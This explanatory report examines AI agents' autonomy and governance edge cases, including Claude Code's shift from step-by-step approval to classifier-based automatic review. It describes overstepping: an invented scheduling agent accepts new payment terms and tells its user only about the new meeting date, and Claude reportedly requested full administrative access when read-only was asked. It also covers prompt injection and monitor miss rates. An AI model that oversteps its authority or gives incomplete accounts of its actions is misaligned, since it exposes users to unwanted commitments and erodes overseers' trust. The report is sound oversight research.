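# AI agents, rising autonomy and new edge cases in governance

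## What are AI agents, autonomy and governance edge cases?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages, changing files, buying goods or working inside a person's account. Earlier AI products mostly produced text or images for someone to look at, while agents often act without a person approving each step. A governance edge case is a situation in which the relevant rule, contract or policy leaves unclear what is allowed, who decided, or who is responsible for the result. Many writers on AI governance expect agents to turn these cases from rare exceptions into everyday problems. That expectation depends on agents' autonomy, which is how far an agent, as deployed, acts without human direction or oversight.

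### How an agent works

Computer scientists have used the word "agent" since the 1970s and still disagree about what it covers, as Lassiter and Bent show in *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Leading companies also emphasize different things. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, emphasizes delegation, defining agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, focuses on how agents work and defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves "agentic AI" for systems of several coordinated agents. The tool-based definition in the opening sentence follows Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's products. This definition is broad, covering a program that runs one web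 search as well as one that works all day, but its advantage is that anyone can check whether a system has tools.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, an engineering guide from December 2024, describes the typical agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop, deciding what to do next based on the results. In an invented example, a freelance designer asks an agent with access to her mailbox and calendar to move Thursday's client meeting to next week. The software around the model sends it her request and a list of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured text that names one tool and its settings, in this case a mailbox search for the client's name. The software runs the search and adds the emails it finds to the model's input. The model reads them and makes its next tool call. By repeating these steps, the agent looks up free times, writes to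 the client from the designer's address and reads the reply. The client accepts Tuesday, adds that the firm now pays within sixty days instead of thirty, and asks for confirmation of both. The agent confirms both, changes the calendar entry and tells the designer only that the meeting has a new date.

Such a loop ends when the model judges the task complete or reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds. Developers can also build in checkpoints where the agent stops and waits for a person.

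Anthropic's guide separates agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the steps beforehand. A workflow for moving meetings might send a standard message with a date in it. It could never have agreed to new payment terms, but if the client had proposed a phone call instead, it couldn't have handled that either. People use agents for tasks whose steps nobody can predict, so nobody can list all of an agent's actions in advance and check them against the rules.

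With a plain chatbot, the designer would have received a draft, pasted it into an email herself and, with luck, noticed the sentence about sixty days. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist and a chair of the International AI Safety Report, says that with chatbots "the human is in the loop", whereas an agent can work on a problem for hours or days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm. A chatbot's protection depends on its reader, and plenty of people send drafts they have barely skimmed, but they do have the chance to check them first.

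The loop also makes agents vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone tries to steer an agent by planting instructions in material it reads. This can happen because the client's emails enter the same stream of text as the designer's request.

This report refers throughout to four parties: the developer, who builds the model or agent; the deployer, who puts it into service; the user, who gives it the task; and the third party, who is affected without having chosen to be involved. In the example, these are an AI company, the firm that sells a scheduling assistant based on the company's model, the designer, and her client. One organisation can fill two of these roles, as Anthropic does when it sells Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on Anthropic's own models. The user can also be another AI system. When a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialised medical agent, the chatbot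 is the agent's user, and the person who asked is the chatbot's user.

### Autonomy is a feature of a deployment

Anthropic treats autonomy as something that emerges in a deployment from the model's behaviour, the product's design and the way the user supervises, and rejects describing a model itself as more or less autonomous. Two people can run the same model in the same product with very different degrees of autonomy. Claude Code, for example, defaults to step-by-step approval, in which a person must accept each consequential action before the agent takes it, but users with about 750 sessions behind them switch to full automatic approval in more than 40 per cent of sessions.

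Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make a similar distinction from the developer's side, between autonomy and capability. They define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only call a calculator has a good deal if it runs unattended all day. To show that autonomy is a design choice, they keep the model, tools and computer the same and follow one request through five levels of autonomy. The user in their example wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

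| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports and completes code on demand | Plans and directs the whole job |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and takes its share of the work, such as reading reports | Edits the plan, does the other share, takes over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and carries out the research, and asks for preferences and expertise | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
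| 4 | Approver | Picks sources, data and report format by itself; stops when it needs a password or a sign-off | Names in advance the actions that need approval, then accepts or rejects them |
| 5 | Observer | Works around every obstacle and delivers a finished report | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

The step from consultant to approver is the easiest to overlook. A Level 3 agent might ask what the report should contain, while a Level 4 agent has already chosen a format and asks for approval. In the designer's case, a Level 3 agent would probably have asked her what she thought of the sixty days. A Level 4 agent would have asked only if she had put contract terms on her list beforehand or if it had recognised them as consequential. Feng and colleagues count that recognition among the unsolved problems of Level 4, along with the danger that bored users approve whatever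 appears on the screen.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels for companies that build their own agents. It traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work, and cites the levels of driving automation as proof that regulation can be based on a scale. The comparison with driving is limited because a car's level describes how it does one job, while an office agent can do several in the same email. Few people would mind if it changed a date at Level 5, but almost everybody would object if it also agreed to a contract that way. The design view is also in tension with Anthropic's usage data. If users loosen the controls as they gain experience, the level that a developer chose describes the product on the day of release, and a rule that relies on that level may be out of date within weeks.

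### What else matters besides autonomy

A regulator cannot judge how much to worry about an AI agent from its autonomy alone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) therefore grade agents on four dimensions, each from 0 to 5, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*.

In their account, *autonomy* is the capacity to act without external direction or control. *Efficacy* is the power to perceive an environment and change it. It depends on how much the agent can do and where it acts: in a simulation, in the outside world through human intermediaries, or directly in physical space. An agent with a narrow range of physical actions and one with substantial influence through human intermediaries both get a grade of 3. *Goal complexity* ranges from a single aim with an obvious path, through goals the agent must split into many competing parts, to goals it generates itself. Constraints add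 complexity, so the designer who typed "move the meeting" gave the agent a simpler goal than the intended one, "move the meeting without agreeing to anything new". *Generality* is the breadth of tasks an agent can handle, from one board game to everything a human mind can do.

The four grades together make up a profile. ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chatbot from 2022, scores 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy, 3 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a model from 2024, scores 3, 3, 4 and 3. Waymo's self-driving car scores 4 on the first three but only 2 on generality, because it only drives. The tools account for much of the difference in efficacy between the two language models. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same model's profile may vary hugely with its environment and the tools that developers attach to it. A regulator therefore can't assess an agent by assessing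 its model alone.

The framework fits office agents less well than robots. An agent that sends an email or places an order needs no human intermediary, but it doesn't handle physical objects either, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have to describe Claude as working mainly through people while sometimes shaping the world more directly. They offer the efficacy grades as rough heuristics, which seems right. The same number can also mean different levels of autonomy in different frameworks. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, uses both frameworks to decide which products to include, and equates grade 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale with Level 2 on Feng's.

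Whether anyone can undo an action is another separate matter. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this depends on the action itself and on how difficult or expensive it is to roll back, whoever authorised it. The designer can restore the old calendar entry in a second, but the email to her client is an irreversible action. She can apologise for the acceptance but cannot unsend it, and this would be equally true if she had approved it.

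### Two meanings of "edge case"

Engineers use "edge case" for an unusual input that a system handles badly. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (Tallam, 2025) gives the example of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that has had trouble detecting stationary objects such as parked emergency vehicles. Nobody disputes what the car should do when it meets a parked fire engine, but getting it to do so is difficult.

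The designer's agent presents nearly the opposite case. The emails were ordinary and every tool call worked, but there is a dispute about what the agent was entitled to do. A more cautious agent would have stopped to ask, which would have avoided the dispute but left the limits of its authority unsettled. The two kinds of edge case can overlap, since a misread email may well lead to a dispute over who pays. But an engineering edge case calls for a better system, while a governance edge case needs a decision from someone with authority.

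Governance edge cases fall roughly into three kinds, and the meeting example contains all three. This grouping is our own and doesn't come from the literature.

**Doubt about permission.** The designer gave the agent access to her mailbox, so technically it could send anything. Its scope of authority, the set of actions she had actually permitted, was smaller, but she never spelled it out, so there is no document to check. Permission to move a meeting surely covers writing to the client. Few people would think it covers changing payment terms, and on that reading the reply was an overeager action, meant to help with the task but beyond the agent's authority. The scope would be different if the client had offered Tuesday only on the new terms, or if the designer had routinely allowed such changes for years.

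**It can be unclear who is responsible.** The designer can object that she never agreed to sixty days. The deployer can reply that she switched on automatic sending, and the developer can say that it only supplied a model. The client saw a message from the designer's address and had no reason to suspect that software wrote it. If the client had hidden the request in invisible text for an agent to find, this would be prompt injection, and much of the blame would shift to the client. But "please confirm both" was in plain view, in a sentence meant for a human reader, and it had the same effect.

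**It may be unclear which rule applies.** The reply might count as an acceptance under contract law. It might also fall under the email service's terms, the deployer's conditions of use, or an AI statute written with other systems in mind. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares eleven regulatory instruments and policy frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, and argues that their failure to deal with agentic systems is structural. If that is right, this doubt will remain even as courts and agencies gain experience with the existing texts.

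One incident often raises all three doubts, but one can be settled while another remains. If the designer had written "agree to whatever they ask", her permission would be clear, but it would still be open whether an AI statute added anything to contract law. If the scheduling assistant had promised to show her every email before sending it and then failed to do so, it would clearly have lacked permission, and the dispute would be over whether the deployer or the developer should bear the loss. Step-by-step approval would have helped only if she had read the whole email before clicking. If the product had replaced her click with automatic review, a software check that allows or blocks actions in a person's place, the outcome would have depended on whether the check could distinguish a new date from a new contract.

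## How much do agents now do without a person approving each step?

In early 2026, people were still involved in most of what AI agents did, though often only to set the task and step in occasionally. In August 2026, automatic review began replacing step-by-step approval as Claude Code's default, first on some plans and later on all of them. Nearly all the detailed figures on this shift come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and gains when customers interrupt it less. The figures can be checked against one another, and in places they don't support the conclusions Anthropic draws from them.

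### A million tool calls

Anthropic's February 2026 study used two sources of data. One was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the connection through which other companies build Claude models into their own products. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic couldn't link the calls into whole tasks. The other source was Claude Code. Because this is Anthropic's own product, the researchers could follow sessions from start to finish, but the data covers only one tool, which people use almost entirely for programming.

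To protect customers' privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the calls instead of reading them themselves. Claude estimated that 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and that 73 per cent had a human in the loop in some way. Anthropic treats both numbers as upper limits. When the researchers checked Claude's judgements by hand, it was nearly always right that nobody was involved, but it sometimes saw a person where there was none. At least 27 per cent of the sample, about 270,000 calls, therefore had no visible human involvement. Some of these may still have gone to a person later, inside a customer's own system, which Anthropic can't see.

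Having a human in the loop also means much less than having one approve each step. The designer who asks her agent to move a meeting is, in a sense, involved in everything it then does, even if she sees none of its emails before they go out.

Only 0.8 per cent of the calls, about 8,000 in the sample, appeared to be irreversible. The share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be much higher, because the sample counts calls and so gives most weight to agents that make many of them. A coding agent may edit files three hundred times in one job without doing anything irreversible. A customer service agent that looks up an order, drafts an answer and sends it makes only three calls, and the last is irreversible.

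Claude also scored every call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and the researchers averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Most groups had low risk. The riskiest tended to involve security, money or medical information. Retrieving patients' records for users, for example, scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Groups with high autonomy were mostly harmless, though one consisted of cryptocurrency trades, which scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk. Anthropic could not tell whether anyone executed those trades, and it believes that many of the most alarming security actions were tests.

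Sending meeting reminders to participants scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. The designer's agent would probably have fallen into a similar group. The one message that accepted new payment terms would then have barely changed an average taken over thousands of harmless reminders.

People were less involved in harder tasks. Humans were involved in some form in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom. Nearly half of all calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Programmers can test code by running it, but lawyers and doctors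 often need as much expertise to check an agent's work as to do it. Habits from programming may therefore spread slowly to other professions, or take a different form there.

### What users do as they gain experience

New Claude Code users, those with fewer than 50 sessions, turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Claude Code did not yet offer automatic review, so neither a person nor a software reviewer decided on each action in those sessions. Part of the rise may be due to the time people need to find the setting, since the product asked for approval by default.

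Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving everything beforehand to watching and stepping in. The Decoder, an AI news site, however, wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

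The reasons for the interruptions support the less generous reading. The most common, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 per cent of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped it because they had what they needed, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may well have prevented damage, but these categories describe people managing a piece of work and give little indication of how often a watching user catches an action the agent had no authority to take.

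Most turns were short, and the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, which leaves little time for anything to go unnoticed. The longest turns grew longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly across model releases, so better models alone can't explain the increase. Growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements probably all contributed. After mid-January the figure fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

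Anthropic infers from these figures that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because METR measured how long a person would need rather than how long the model ran. A 50 per cent chance of success is also a poor reason to stop checking the work. As The Decoder notes, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI promote a similar story, and all three companies sell the products they say people underuse.

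Anthropic's figures on its own staff are better evidence that agents can work with less human intervention and still get good results. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But these users are experts who work for the company that builds the tool.

The agent can also stop by itself. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason it stopped was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), while 11 per cent of stops were to ask for approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic calls such stops an important kind of oversight, but cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right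 moments.

### From asking first to automatic review

Step-by-step approval was still Claude Code's default when Anthropic gathered these figures, but that changed within months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) records that the company introduced automatic review, called "auto mode", on 24 March 2026, at first as a preview for one of its business plans. The company opened the option to all users on 10 July.

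In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, replaces the person who clicks "approve". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March, describes how this works. The classifier doesn't check actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, or edits inside the project, which the user can review and reverse later. It compares every other action with what the user asked for and with more than twenty kinds of action it should block, such as destroying data or sending it outside the organisation. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user.

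In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the account. A classifier blocked the action because the access didn't match the request.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change of default on 7 August. It took effect on 14 August for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA*, a notice on the technology site 9to5Mac. Users who had chosen another mode could keep it. The change came later for large companies on the Enterprise plan and customers paying through the API, whose sessions still started with manual approval in late September, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. By late November, eight months after automatic review began as a preview, Anthropic described auto mode as the starting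 mode on every plan for people using the current version of Claude Code in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code.

Claude Code still starts in manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health privacy law. It also starts in manual mode when a script launches it with nobody at the keyboard, and it then refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged for it in advance.

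According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although Claude still asks when the user's instructions depend on it. In February, Anthropic had counted these questions as oversight and encouraged other developers to train their models to ask them. The designer's agent needed to ask one, and the nudge makes such questions less likely. Nobody can tell from the number of blocked actions how many useful questions the agent didn't ask.

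*Running auto mode in production*, a post by Molly Vorwerck on Anthropic's blog, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default (Vorwerck, 2026). An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and that it ran until 5 a.m., leaving him three sets of code changes to review. In February, Anthropic had observed people monitoring agents and stepping in, but nobody was watching this one for most of that time.

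On 22 October, Anthropic announced that automatic review would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the following week. It is unclear whether this happened on schedule. Anthropic's *Release notes* have no entry for it up to 12 November, but they also have none for the August change in Claude Code, so the missing entry is only weak evidence of a delay. Anthropic's guide to the Chrome extension does list automatic approval as the default in one place, the side panel for Cowork, its agent for office work.

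Other products from the same company still require approval for some actions. Claude Duet, an assistant that works in the background on a user's connected accounts, was released as a research preview on 21 October. It reads and drafts by itself but needs the user's approval to send a message, make a payment, sign a document or delete anything, according to HK01's *Anthropic推主動AI助理 關機照常幫你工作 付款簽約須先獲授權*. It may not trade securities or move money between accounts even if the user agrees. On 20 November, Anthropic brought computer use, which lets Claude click and type in ordinary programs, to its Team and Enterprise plans but left it off by default. An administrator has to switch it on, and each user has to approve the applications Claude uses, as Menow's *Claude peut cliquer dans vos logiciels* explains.

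### Agents from other companies

Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub has taken a more cautious step in the same direction. On 26 October 2026 it made "assisted permissions" generally available in GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant. A language model assesses each request to run a command, open a web address or access part of the file system (Thomas, *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement*). Copilot carries out the requests that the model classes as clearly safe, and a person decides on the rest. Users have to turn this mode on, and employers can forbid it. If it isn't available, Copilot falls back on manual approval.

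When Copilot's reviewer can't classify an action, it refers the decision to the user, whereas the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocks the action and usually leaves the agent to find another way. Copilot's users therefore keep control of these cases but are interrupted more often. OpenAI's coding agent Codex offers both an automatic review mode and a mode called Full Access, but the names don't indicate how many people use each.

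Coding tools are also a poor guide to agents in general. In a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which Anthropic cites, agents in production tended to be simple and supervised by humans. Anthropic also cites a 2025 analysis by Yang and colleagues of usage data from Perplexity, an AI search company, in which productivity and learning tasks dominated. Both studies date from before automatic review became a common setting, but they are a useful corrective to stories about agents that program through the night. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* is less helpful here because it catalogues products, and a product's features don't show how much freedom its users give it.

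The two pictures are compatible because a survey of deployments counts a bank's supervised agent that answers one kind of question the same as an engineer's agent that works through the night, while a count of actions gives far more weight to the engineer's. Coding agents were also in regular use by April 2026. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, Anthropic put average use of the tool at 20 hours per week and found that the share of GitHub projects with coding agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

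### Did step-by-step approval work?

Anthropic justifies the new default by arguing that the old one gave little protection. It said in August that Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts; in March it had put the figure at 93 per cent. It attributes the high approval rate to approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people approve commands without paying attention. If 97 of every 100 commands are fine, an attentive reviewer will approve 97 of them. Anthropic also reports that users rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans Claude presented for approval, so people evidently read some of what an agent shows them. But someone who rejects a plan may just want a different style or direction. The gap between rejecting 3 per cent of commands and 39 per cent of plans may therefore reflect the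 difference between the two tasks as much as how closely people pay attention.

The settings people chose are better evidence. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off. For these users, automatic review added a check. Claude Code also suspends the very broad rules while auto mode is on.

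To measure attention to permission prompts directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

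Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Automatic review blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused just 6 commands that automatic review would have allowed, so adding their decisions would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. Neither blocked the remaining 110. A person who saw only a handful of prompts a day might do better, but the experiment did not include such people.

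The testers worked in an artificial environment, on a project that wasn't theirs, and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. A programmer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompts. This is the experiment's main weakness, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if people were three times as careful with their own work, they would catch only about 41 per cent. The result applies only to prompts for single commands and to ordinary reviewers, not to an expert whose job is to check changes to a critical system.

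Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 per cent of the time. After 50 or more prompts the figure was about 5 per cent, while the software's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue well, but people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so part of the drop could come from differences between testers. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because about five in six dangerous commands got through even near the start. The testers may have found commands hard to judge or trusted the tool from the beginning.

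Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. It had a model grade each session on the severity of the harm, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automatic review.

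This comparison is much weaker than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves. Anthropic advises them to review changes to important systems by hand, and some customers do. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when a session touches live infrastructure. If others behave like him, the manual sessions already contained more dangerous work, and would have had more serious accidents even if both forms of review were equally good. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, and the safety system may have flagged the two modes at different rates, so they don't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions.

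There is good evidence that ordinary users asked to approve each command miss most of the dangerous ones. The evidence that automatic review reduces actual harm is only suggestive. A study that randomly assigned real users to manual approval or automatic review would be far more convincing.

### How much does automatic review miss?

Anthropic had to balance catching dangerous actions against blocking harmless ones when it built a classifier to review what agents do. According to its engineering post from March, the classifier works in two stages, a quick first pass that errs towards blocking and a slower second pass that rechecks whatever the first flagged. The first pass alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of overeager ones. Adding the second pass cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4 per cent but raised the share of overeager actions missed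 to 17 per cent. Anthropic gave up some safety for fewer interruptions, which is defensible for many tasks.

The miss rate depends heavily on what the classifier has to catch:

| What the classifier had to catch | Where the cases came from | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions (March 2026) | 52 real cases from sessions of Anthropic's staff | 17% |
| Clearly dangerous commands (August 2026) | The experiment with 1,053 testers | 11% |
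| Deliberate attacks (August 2026) | Synthetic cases from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | 7% |

The March figure rests on about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could be quite different, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Those 52 cases are still the closest to the designer's problem. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's consent as covering the action. Obviously destructive commands are easier to catch than ordinary ones the user never authorised.

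In March the company called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks and "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand. The August announcement instead compares auto mode with a typical user, and auto mode does better. Both statements can be true because careful reviewers seem to be rare, but the new default applies to them as well unless they change it.

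Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic review. Claude's resistance seems to come mostly from the models themselves, since attacks on them succeeded in only 0.09 per cent of attempts on average even without automatic review. The test is therefore good evidence that Claude resists these particular attacks, but weak evidence that automatic review helps. It also left out the safeguards that both companies build into their own browser extensions, and OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

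Simon Willison, a programmer who has long written about the security of AI agents, accepts that automatic review beats asking people to approve actions constantly. But in his comment on the new default, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), he points to the 11 per cent of commands that got through and asks for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools they could use to do harm. This has a clear advantage over human or software review because it doesn't depend on recognising a bad action in time. But it also takes away much of what makes an agent useful. Without access to the designer's mailbox, an assistant can't agree to new payment terms or move her meeting.

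### Should rules require approval of every action?

Anthropic argued in February that regulators should not require humans to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anything safer. It said they should focus on whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion. It reports that customers on its business plans who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes, although this may be because keen users adopted it first. Mitchell and colleagues, whom Anthropic cites, argued nearly the opposite in 2025, saying that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents because risk grows with autonomy. They were objecting to more than auto mode, where a user can still step in, but their argument explains why many people are reluctant to give up the approval prompt.

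The evidence favours Anthropic on this narrow point. A prompt that people approve 97 per cent of the time, and that stopped about one dangerous command in seven in testing, is a weak safeguard. A rule requiring it everywhere would mostly produce unread approvals. These might still serve as a record of who accepted what, which may matter in disputes about responsibility, but that record could also shift blame onto users who never had a realistic chance to check.

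Anthropic's alternative is less well supported. Monitoring works only if someone is watching and stepping in can still help. The Nuro engineer was asleep, and stepping in won't help once an email to a client has gone out. The study's reassuring averages come mainly from programming, where people can reverse most mistakes, and Anthropic expects agents to spread into fields with higher stakes.

Some people who use auto mode every day still approve certain actions themselves. The Nuro engineer runs it for all his own coding but switches back to manual approval when Claude comments on a colleague's work. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, an engineering manager has configured it not to approve messages to other people, such as emails. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," the Gusto engineer told Vorwerck. A vendor picked these satisfied customers for its blog,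 so they can't be taken as representative of users in general. Still, they keep approval for the same sort of action that Claude Duet asks about, one that reaches another person or can't be undone.

Even in programming, human approval of finished work is becoming optional. Engineers who let an agent work overnight have usually reviewed its changes in the morning. In November 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Ship, which lets an agent also review those changes and approve the routine ones under a policy the team has written. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports that Anthropic's own Claude Code team more than doubled the number of changes it accepted between June and September, while the share it later had to reverse fell by more than 40 per cent. Anthropic warns that the tool may miss bugs and security problems, and advises most customers to start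 by letting it only observe. With both auto mode and Claude Ship switched on, a routine change can go from request to finished product without a person approving anything except the policy.

Requiring approval only for consequential actions would try people's patience much less than requiring it for every command. Fewer prompts may not be enough, though, since testers who had just started the task approved most of the dangerous commands. Whether the requirement worked would also depend on what the prompts showed. The designer would probably have approved one that read "Send reply to client?", but "Accept payment within 60 days instead of 30?" might have made her stop, if the software had recognised the new term.

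## Why would greater autonomy make rare cases routine?

The main argument that autonomy will make governance edge cases routine is about volume. If one action in a thousand raises a question that no rule settles, a person who takes fifty actions a day will meet such a question about once every twenty days, but a company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day will meet about a hundred daily. Agents are also working for longer, combining more tools and accounts, replacing people who used to settle these questions without anyone noticing, and often running on the same few models. There is good reason to expect more cases, but we can't say how many because nobody seems to have measured how often an agent's actions raise such questions.

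The writers this argument draws on mostly discuss harm in general rather than unclear rules. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) urged researchers to anticipate the harms of agents before companies deployed them widely. They call a system more agentic when its users specify less about how to reach a goal, when it affects the world more directly, without a person in between, when it behaves more as if pursuing one measurable objective, and when it plans further ahead. Two of these features affect how often unclear cases arise. Vaguer instructions leave more for the agent to decide, which should make doubt more likely at each action, and longer plans mean more actions for each instruction.

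### More actions and longer runs

The expected number of governance edge cases is the number of actions agents take multiplied by the chance that each action raises one. Nobody has measured that chance, but suppose, for illustration, that it is one in a thousand. A human assistant who takes fifty actions a day would then meet an edge case about once every twenty working days. If a firm's agents took 100,000 actions a day, they would meet about a hundred edge cases daily, even if the chance per action were the same.

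About eight in a thousand tool calls in Anthropic's large sample appeared irreversible. The assumed p would be right if one in eight of those calls, and no others, raised an unsettled question. The true value could easily be higher or lower.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, describes how agents multiply what one person can do, mainly as a benefit. For example, a radiology tool that compiles reports and asks patients basic follow-up questions without supervision leaves the radiologist time to see many more patients. Shavit and colleagues expect AI's effects in general to come sooner and to become more frequent and more pronounced as systems become more agentic. Agents also multiply doubtful cases. A tool that questions thousands of patients will sooner or later get an answer that sounds like an emergency,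 and somebody must decide beforehand how it should respond.

Longer runs change what a single user experiences. The chance that one action raises no edge case is 1 − p, so the chance that n actions in a row raise none is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one case in the run is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. With the assumed p of 0.001, this comes to 4.9 per cent for a run of 50 actions and 63 per cent for a run of 1,000. The agent doesn't have to get any worse along the way. The result depends heavily on p, though, as the chances of at least one case under three assumed values show:

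| Actions in the run | p = 0.0001 (assumed) | p = 0.001 (assumed) | p = 0.01 (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 18.1% | 86.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |

With the middle value, someone who gives an agent a fifty-action job each day could go a month without an edge case and would reasonably regard them as exceptions, while someone who leaves it to take a thousand actions overnight should expect one most mornings. With the lowest value, even the overnight user would see one only about every ten days. Most runs are still short, so for now this part of the argument applies mainly to a minority of heavy users.

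During a long run, an agent also has to make many decisions based on one instruction. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) discusses a challenge from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Kolt asks whether the agent may use any platform, whether the instruction contains unstated limits, how often the agent must report back or ask for consent, and whether it may hand parts of the job to other agents. The user's instruction doesn't answer these questions, and each could come up many times during the task.

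### More combinations of tools and accounts

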